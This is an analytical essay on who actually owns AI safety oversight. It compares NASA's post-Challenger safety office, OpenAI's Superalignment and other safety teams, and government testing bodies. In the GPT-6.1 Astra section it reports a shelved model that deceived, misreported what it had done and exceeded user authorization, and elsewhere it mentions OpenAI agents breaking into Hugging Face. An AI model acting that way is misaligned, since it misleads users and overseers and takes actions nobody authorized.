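The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because the rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed in the cold. In a conference call with NASA managers the evening before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had argued against launching. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, reported in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program" that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative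 either.

NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff were supposed to track hazards, analyze recurring faults and bring serious ones to senior managers. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, but the staff had done little or no analysis of the trend. The agency's chief engineer had overall responsibility for this work and a staff of 20 at headquarters. One of the 20 spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two of the main space centers, the safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were checking. One of these was the Marshall center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Its safety staff had been shrinking while the number of flights rose.

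The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the head of NASA. The office would have enough staff, direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and independence from the programs it oversaw. NASA created an office the same year. A requirement map made in 1987 would have listed a new and apparently much stronger owner.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the shuttle program's managers did not pursue them. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1. Safety staff had attended the meetings where the foam was discussed, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had passively gone along with the analysis instead of challenging it. Some safety officials heard about the idea of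 getting images, but they deferred to the program's managers.

The board traced much of this to money and authority. The Rogers Commission had intended the headquarters safety office to be responsible for carrying out safety work, but the office only set policy and gave advice. It had no direct authority over the shuttle program's own safety staff, let alone over the managers who decided whether to seek images. The safety staff depended largely on the shuttle program for funding and couldn't run their own detailed analyses. In meetings, they could either endorse the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The board recommended giving the safety office its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety, much of which the Rogers Commission had asked for in 1986.

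In 1986 safety staff were absent from the decisions, which is policy–practice decoupling. By 2003 they were present, and an outsider checking attendance lists would have seen a clear improvement, but their presence made little difference. That is much closer to means–ends decoupling.

It's uncertain whether a stronger safety office would have saved either crew. Managers heard the engineers' warning about *Challenger* and launched anyway, and they might have overruled a safety representative too. But the case shows that a new office can leave the old limiting components in place, even when it is created after a disaster and under close public attention.

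### Innocent explanations

None of this requires anyone to be cynical. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence people show in a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the most reasonable way to get staff to do their best. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies let local units respond without coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

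Many gaps arise because governments assign tasks before they provide the money and staff to carry them out. A minister can announce an institute in an afternoon, but the legislature may not vote on its budget until the following year. In the meantime the institute has a name, a task and perhaps a director, so a compiler will correctly record it as the owner. Recruitment can take even longer, because candidates are scarce, AI companies pay them more, and work on weapons or unreleased models may require a security clearance. The EU's AI Office, for example, has had to hire staff while its duties were taking effect.

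A task can also grow faster than the team. Say that ten people can properly test this year's five frontier models. Next year the team grows to 15, which is generous by government standards, but there are ten models, and each takes twice as long to test because it can do more. The work has quadrupled and now needs 40 people, so the team can do three-eighths of it, even though its managers have made no mistake.

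These explanations differ in how long the problem is likely to last. A late budget usually arrives, and an institute with money can eventually fill its posts. But when a task keeps outgrowing its team, the shortfall gets worse every year unless something else changes. In all three cases, nobody is doing the full set of tests this year.

### Telling a young body from a stagnant one

The strongest objection is that capable institutions often start out weak. In 1906 the American body that became the Food and Drug Administration could act against a mislabeled medicine only after it was on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, it gained the power to review a drug's safety before sale. In 1962 it gained the power to demand proof that a drug works. A critic who dismissed it as a nominal owner in 1910 would have been right at the time, but might have helped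 to end an agency that later became capable. A mandate can attract staff, and an advisory committee can earn enough trust to be given power.

*Building State Capability* supports part of this reply. Builders can get a cable across a gorge by first shooting a thread over it, then using the thread to pull a string, the string to pull a rope, and the rope to pull the cable. The thread can't carry traffic, but the method depends on it. But Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think that government agencies in rich countries became strong by proving, against opposition, that they could do the work. On this view, a weak organization grows not through time alone but by performing tasks it can manage, under pressure to show results. An organization that already looks strong may face less of that pressure.

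A weak organization may improve with time, which is a good reason not to close it. That possibility doesn't justify marking its row in the map as covered, because a regulator that won't be excellent until 2036 can't stop a dangerous release in 2026.

A compiler needs figures from at least two dates to tell whether an organization is growing, and the figures should measure the task rather than the organization. The table tracks two invented institutes in different countries.

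| Year | Releases that Institute A tested in depth | Releases that Institute B tested in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 3 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Institute A is catching up with its task while Institute B is falling further behind. Yet both could truthfully announce record output every year, and both might have doubled their staff.

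Pritchett and colleagues turn this comparison into a rough calculation by dividing the distance left by the pace so far. On a scale of government effectiveness where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. Even if it had started from 1 at independence in 1948, it would have gained only 1.5 points in 60 years, and at that pace the remaining 7.5 points would take another 300 years. Institute A has gained 40 percentage points in two years and has 40 left, so at the same pace it needs about two more years. This forecast is crude because it assumes steady progress, and the American drug regulator grew in jumps. But when a director asks for more time, the calculation still shows whether the amount requested is plausible.

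The component that limits a body's capacity needs a separate check, because the body can improve everything else and still be unable to do the task. If an institute lacks authority, a bigger laboratory is weak evidence of growth, and one developer postponing a launch because of the institute's findings is much better evidence. The body's response after somebody pointed out the shortage is also useful evidence. If it is growing, it can usually show that it got at least part of what it lacked. Having only another reorganization planned suggests that it is stagnant.

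NASA's safety organization would have failed this check long before 2003. Shuttles flew 87 missions between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and brought every crew home, so the flight record offered little evidence of the problem. Funding was a better indicator. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NASA centralize funding for its safety organizations. Thirteen years later, the *Columbia* investigators found that the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for most of its funding.

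## Safety teams inside AI companies

Like the shuttle's safety staff, a safety team inside an AI company depends for its resources on the organization whose work it checks. It often runs short of computing power, because experiments on large models need the same chips the company uses to build and sell its products. OpenAI is a well-documented example, mainly because many of its safety staff have left and some have spoken publicly.

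### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to do this, and warned that such systems could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. It wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and running it on "vast amounts of compute". The plan depended on this computing power, and OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

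Anyone compiling a requirement map that summer would have had good reason to mark this research as covered. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had been head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Leike said that most of the earlier alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The team also had access to OpenAI's models and what looked like a large budget.

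OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published later in Fortune, describes what happened to the promised computing power, according to a half-dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work.

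The sources said the team had never received the 20%, or anything close to it. Its computing power came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The vice president of research delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer was among those involved in the decisions. The team therefore had to compete for chips every quarter while pursuing a four-year goal, and the executives who allocated the chips also had other research to supply.

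The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. An outsider who followed the team's publications would have had no way of knowing about the experiments it never ran.

Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. In November 2023 he voted with other members of OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever stepped down from the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the attempt to fire Altman. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start,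 which, if true, means that even Sutskever had not been able to get it enough.

The component that limited the team was computing power, which is part of an owner's budget. The team was short of it because no member had authority over how OpenAI divided its chips. Sutskever's influence had substituted for that authority, but the team lost that influence when he fell out with the chief executive.

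Leike supported the anonymous sources' account when he wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were close to the team and may have exaggerated how badly OpenAI treated it, but they also had something to lose, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity (shares already earned) from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, the people who knew about the shortage had a strong reason to keep quiet, and the public heard about it only after the team was gone.

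Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by saying that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful ones safe. This is a defensible priority, but testing the next model is a different task from learning to control one far smarter than its testers. Some of the researchers may have continued their old work in their new jobs, but anyone compiling a map of safety requirements would have needed to ask again who owned the second task.

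### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The table uses an invented total of 1,000 chips secured by OpenAI by July 2023 to show how many the team would have received under each reading.

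| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 |

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman and OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor summarized in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. In the example, that would be 10 to 20 chips in the first year. OpenAI would have fallen far short on the first two readings but been on schedule on the third.

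Other wording in the pledge gave OpenAI even more room. The company dedicated the computing power to solving the problem and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count chips it gave to other teams. It also based the promised share on the computing power it had "secured to date". If it later tripled its chips to 3,000, the promised 200 would be less than 7% of its total. On the third reading, most of the commitment falls due between July 2026 and July 2027, when 17% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power will presumably be a small amount for the company.

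The New Yorker's figure has a similar weakness, because it isn't clear what total the 1% to 2% is a share of. Some of its sources may also have already spoken to Kahn, in which case it adds less evidence than an independent count would. But uncertainty about the total can't explain the whole shortfall. OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months the team existed for 2% of it to equal 20% of what the company had in July 2023.

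In 2023 most readers probably took OpenAI's pledge to mean that the team would have a fifth of the company's chips. But the loosest reading would allow the company to do almost nothing for three years, so the pledge was poor evidence that the team had a budget.

### Reorganizations since 2024

Superalignment was one of several OpenAI safety teams that closed, changed leaders or moved.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
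|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment and reassigned its staff |
| July 2024 | Moved the head of its Preparedness team to other work |
| Late 2024 | Closed the AGI Readiness team after its leader resigned |
| Spring 2025 | Spread Preparedness work over several teams as its next head stepped down |
| February 2026 | Confirmed that it had closed the Mission Alignment team |
| Early July 2026 | Put its safety teams under a research executive as its head of safety systems left |
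| Late July 2026 | Disbanded the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single AI system as smart as any person. When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for such a system. Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in a 2026 trial that OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, so she left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is useful when a company offers the reassurance that it has kept everyone from a closed team, because the team's work can stop even if its members stay on the payroll. However, she said that Superalignment also closed at the end of 2024, which is about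 seven months too late.

The Preparedness team has the most confusing history. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a 2025 post from the newsletter Obsolete, reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, without a public announcement. A former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down less than a year later to write code for a healthcare team. A spokesperson then said that several teams shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now handled governance.

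In early 2026 OpenAI hired another head of preparedness. In July its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. The company also placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

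The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added OpenAI's reply a day later, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. Constantin notes in the update that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each took a subject. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

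So the two sides largely agree on who does the work, but disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Someone compiling a map does not need to settle that, and it matters more whether anyone still compares risks across subjects. A model might look acceptable to the biologists and to the cyber specialists but be dangerous if someone combined its abilities. Constantin concludes that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI could reply that Jain, to whom all the leaders report, has one. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether one executive has time to do that properly while also running the rest of safety.

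Continuity is part of real capacity, and in a little over two years OpenAI went through two heads of preparedness, brought in another and replaced its head of safety systems. These changes don't prove that the company neglects safety, since it has grown very quickly and its product and research executives have left or changed jobs too. But staff can lose track of who is doing what when teams are reorganized often. One former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This person also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises or who was working on them. That is only one person's experience, but if an employee couldn't tell who was responsible for the work, someone compiling a map from public sources is unlikely to be able to.

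### A team called Mission Alignment

The team closed in February 2026 had six or seven people, and accounts of its work conflict. To people who remember Superalignment, the closure looks like another loss to safety research.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, says the team was created to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a spokesperson describes it as a support unit that explained the mission to employees and the public. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* also mentions this communication work, but adds that the team was responsible for some aspects of safe and trustworthy AI development, such as ensuring that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the mission.

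If the spokesperson's description is complete, closing the team probably took little away from AI safety, and any map that listed it under safety research had been wrong since 2024. If Data Phoenix is right, OpenAI gave up a small internal check on its conduct. The word "alignment" in the team's name doesn't show which is right, because it can refer to a technical problem in AI or to getting a company's staff to work toward the same goals.

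OpenAI's own pages favor the communication account, but they also show that a team can still be described as active after it closes. In April 2026, about two months after the team closed, OpenAI posted a biography of its former leader, Joshua Achiam, on its forum (OpenAI, 2026). The biography gave his new title, chief futurist, but then introduced him as the head of Mission Alignment, whose job was "defining and evangelizing the mission". A compiler who relied on it would have listed a closed team as the owner of a task that may never have been its responsibility.

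The spokesperson said that the team's former members were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say where in the company they had gone. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Separate and integrated teams

OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety staff out of separate teams and into its wider research organization. After it closed its Superalignment team, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Engineers who see the safety team as an obstacle will probably share less information with it.

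Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for integration when he merged the teams in July 2026. He wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened greatly, making safety work harder to coordinate than ever (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). He said he hoped safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions" (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

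This argument has merit, since a fault is usually easier to correct during training than in the week before a launch, and testers who work alongside the engineers hear about a new model long before anyone else. But the memo also describes a fast-growing workload, and a merger does not by itself add people to handle it. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, the company called such descriptions unfair and said its practices remained rigorous. Shorter release cycles make it harder to give testers more time, whichever team they belong to.

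The objection to integration is that the team answers to the people it checks. If the same executive is responsible for research and for safety, a three-month delay to fix a dangerous fault also delays that executive's own research program. The executive may still make the right decision, but colleagues will settle the conflict in an ordinary management meeting, and outsiders may never learn of it. A separate team at least makes neglect easier to notice, because journalists can report when it loses its leaders or closes.

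Superalignment is weaker evidence against separate teams than it first appears. It had its own name, leaders and staff, but it had little real independence because its chips came from the common budget and executives outside the team decided how many it got. Its failure shows that separation on an organization chart isn't enough, but leaves open how a team with its own guaranteed chips would have done.

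Whether a safety team should be independent or integrated with the engineers probably depends on its task. Superalignment did research, so it needed chips, new models and help from engineers much more than power over releases. An integrated team can get all of these if its managers want the research done. A team that decides whether a model is safe enough to release must be able to refuse people who badly want to release it, which is hard when those people control its budget and promotions. A company can combine the two arrangements by placing its testers among the engineers and giving the power to delay a launch to a small body that reports to the board.

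OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that might do this. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. He had left it by September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in April 2025 explained the committee's role in more detail. The framework also introduced the Safety Advisory Group, whose leader decided what evaluations showed and which safeguards were necessary, but it did not name the group's members. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the members work for the executives whose models they judge.

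### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that safety staff at OpenAI do have some power over releases came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI said it had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. The company had planned to release the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without asking them. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain, by then described as head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on describing its work to the user. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its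 predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI gave something up by shelving the model, which was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks. The timing was also awkward, since the company announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. The case passes every stage in the count of releases used for effective coverage: OpenAI's staff had the model before release, examined it well enough to find serious faults, and reported the result. That result changed the decision, so internal testing at a leading developer has had a real effect at least once.

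The coverage doesn't show how much authority the safety staff have. Rai, The Free Press Journal and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* attribute the decision to the company and don't identify the person or committee that made it. Jain may have had the power to stop the release, or may have given advice that Altman accepted. Only a conflict with executives who wanted to go ahead could show which, and none of the three articles describes one.

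The faults also gave OpenAI commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or uses outside tools without permission, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held the model back too. After the summer's security incidents, another one would have been more damaging to OpenAI. There would be much better evidence that safety concerns can stop a release if OpenAI held back a model that was honest, obedient, and very popular with trial users but could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The danger from that model would fall mainly on people who weren't customers, so OpenAI would have less commercial reason to stop it.

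Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything involving safety and alignment. This is reasonable, since a model that asks permission for every step is nearly useless. But it suggests that the model's usefulness counted in the decision, so a more impressive model with the same faults might have passed. It would help to know whether OpenAI wrote down its standard before running the tests, because a standard fixed in advance is harder to relax as a launch date approaches.

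The decision to shelve the model came less than three months after Chen merged safety with research, and his supporters could fairly cite it as a success for integration. From one case, nobody can tell whether the merger caused the decision or whether a separate team would have reached it sooner. It is also unclear how many other models OpenAI released over the objections of its safety staff, so the shelving could be part of a strong record or an exception.

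A company that shelves a release still has the model. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI will investigate what made the model worse and keep refining it. A requirement map should therefore have separate rows for "someone stops dangerous releases" and "someone controls dangerous models inside the company", and this evidence is relevant only to the first.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

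OpenAI's record is a poor guide to its competitors. People know about Superalignment's access to chips because its leaders resigned in public, former colleagues talked to reporters, and two journalists wrote a long investigation. A company whose staff rarely leave or talk could be treating its safety team much better or much worse than OpenAI did. If a compiler marks down only OpenAI, the other four companies benefit from having fewer leaks.

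A company's published test results show only part of its capacity. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published findings that their best models were close to meaningfully helping non-experts make biological weapons. Anthropic therefore had people who could run such tests and were allowed to report an uncomfortable result. That is good evidence of expertise and access, but it doesn't show whether the same people could stop a release. Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market. Its staff may have tested the model thoroughly, but outsiders could not read the results.

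Comparing the number of safety staff at different companies would be misleading without knowing what the staff do. One company might count the people who filter abusive messages, while another counts only those who study whether a model could deceive its makers. A company that reports the share of computing power it gives to safety needs to state which teams may use it, in which year, and what total the share is based on. OpenAI's pledge left out these details.

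Outsiders have even more difficulty establishing whether a safety team can stop a release. The Free Press Journal calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Because such cases are rare, the lack of a public example at another company is weak evidence that its safety team has no power to stop a release. Someone compiling a map should record that team's authority as unknown until there is evidence about that company.

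## Government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The main reason to have government testers is that, unlike an AI company's own safety staff, they don't work for the executives whose models they judge. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have one body that someone mapping AI safety requirements would naturally list as the owner of outside testing or supervision of frontier models.

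The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union's is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

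| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations (November 2026) | The government's main office for frontier AI (July 2026) | Supervising the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act |
| Legal powers | None over developers (July 2026) | No direct regulatory powers (July 2026) | Can demand information, investigate and fine (since August 2, 2026) |
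| Budget | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year (estimated from comparisons of July and November 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | More than three times CAISI's (July 2026) | About 145, with 36 to 40 in the AI safety unit (2026) |
| Access | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | Can demand it for models on the market |
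| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | Works under the Commission, which decides on fines |
| Limiting component | Authority | Authority, if a developer refuses | Probably expert staff |

The American and British bodies lack legal powers, yet the British one appears to have much more influence. The European office has legal powers, but it has had them only since August and has few specialists to use them.

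### The American center's experts and money

The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main contact in government for testing AI. The center arranges voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The nuclear safety convention would not allow a regulator to combine such roles, because promoting an industry gives a regulator a reason to overlook its faults.

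The center's staff are its main strength. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, reports a widespread view that the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI has also praised the center and asked the government to give it more resources and responsibilities.

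OpenAI's praise for the center is mixed evidence because the center tests its models. OpenAI may admire the testers' skill, but it may also prefer a civilian body without legal powers to the security officials who were trying to take over the work. Those officials might delay the release of a model they considered too risky.

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, thought it needed about $100 million a year, but accepted that nobody yet knew the right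 figure.

The center also lacks settled methods for some of its work. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A bigger budget would let the center run more tests, but the center would also have to work out which tests are worth running.

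The center's access depends on developers' consent, and the public record of that consent is unreliable. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before releasing them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement had disappeared by the following Monday.

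White House officials had told the center to take the web page down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Deleting the page doesn't cancel the agreement, and Microsoft describes its partnerships with the American and British governments in its own post, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. But someone compiling a map who relied on the government's website that week would have found no agreement to record.

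### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the removal came after officials realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. Neither account mentions a fault in his work.

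The center would still have plenty of candidates if a rule barred current shareholders in AI companies from jobs there. Excluding anyone who once worked for a company the administration dislikes leaves fewer, and the next candidate has to wonder which companies will be out of favor in a year.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had a long career in government science and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. If so, his departure is weaker evidence of a crisis than it looks, but it also means that the center had a director who was meant to stay for only four days that year, during Burns's tenure.

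Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the center's acting director. He had reportedly spent several weeks considering candidates for the permanent job, but on November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader. An acting director can keep the tests running, but it is harder for someone who already runs a large agency and expects to hand over the center soon to spend months arguing for its place in White House decisions.

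### The halt to published assessments

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order. The center kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to get more say over evaluations. They also thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

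The Associated Press overgeneralized when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The center's official page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In July the center and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. By mid-November NIST had announced guidance, issued under the center's new name, on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI.

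Both assessments from after the reported halt are of Chinese models, so the halt may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Members of Congress were asking about the halt in August.

Publishing is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can put pressure on a company. A developer can ignore a private warning from the center with few consequences, but it will find it harder to ignore one that customers and journalists have read. The center may be justified in withholding details that would help attackers, but it could still publish its overall judgment. If it can't publish even that, it depends on other officials to act on its findings.

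The halt also makes the center harder to assess. Its testing may be better than ever, but a compiler can no longer check this by reading its reports on American models. Cairncross has since left his post, and it's unclear whether his instruction still applies.

### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Two decisions in 2026 suggest that the center's findings have little influence. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after growing alarm about what Mythos could do in a cyberattack, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the center played only a peripheral part in both decisions.

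The Commerce Department, the center's parent department, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, using authority that the center lacks. In practice, according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president. They included the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the venture capitalist David Sacks, and several business leaders. Transformer also cites a Politico report that names seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked for the center.

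Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

In the count of releases used to measure effective coverage, this case passes most of the stages but fails the last. The model fell within the center's mandate and staff could test it, though perhaps not for long, but their results don't appear to have changed the decision. Transformer's account relies partly on inference and partly on reports by others, and officials may have used the center's findings without saying so. Even if they did, no rule required anyone to consult the center on this release or the next.

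The case also shows why "the government can stop a dangerous release" and "the government's testers can stop a dangerous release" should be separate rows in a map. The United States clearly managed the first, at least for a while. But officials who don't have to listen to the testers may stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

### Reporting to the White House

By November the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think working more closely with the president's staff could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

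Both could be right. The center's problem in the decisions on Anthropic's models was that it wasn't among the people who made them. Reporting to the White House might change that, but it would also make the center more dependent on officials who have already removed one director, taken down an announcement and stopped publications. The old arrangement didn't protect the center from any of that, so it may have little independence to lose.

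Another weakness of an informal arrangement is that outsiders can't see what it requires. If a law or published order required the center to give the White House its findings before a decision, a journalist could later ask whether it had. Nobody can easily check whether officials have followed an informal request, or notice when they drop it.

### Six times the funding, or eight

Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of the American CAISI, while the Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight. The ratios differ mostly because the two outlets use different totals for CAISI.

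The Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, because the loan covers two years. That brings the American total to about $15 million for 2026.

The two reports imply similar British budgets. The Associated Press's figures give $80 million (eight times $10 million), and Transformer's give just under $90 million (almost six times $15 million). The difference could come from rounding, exchange rates or the choice of year.

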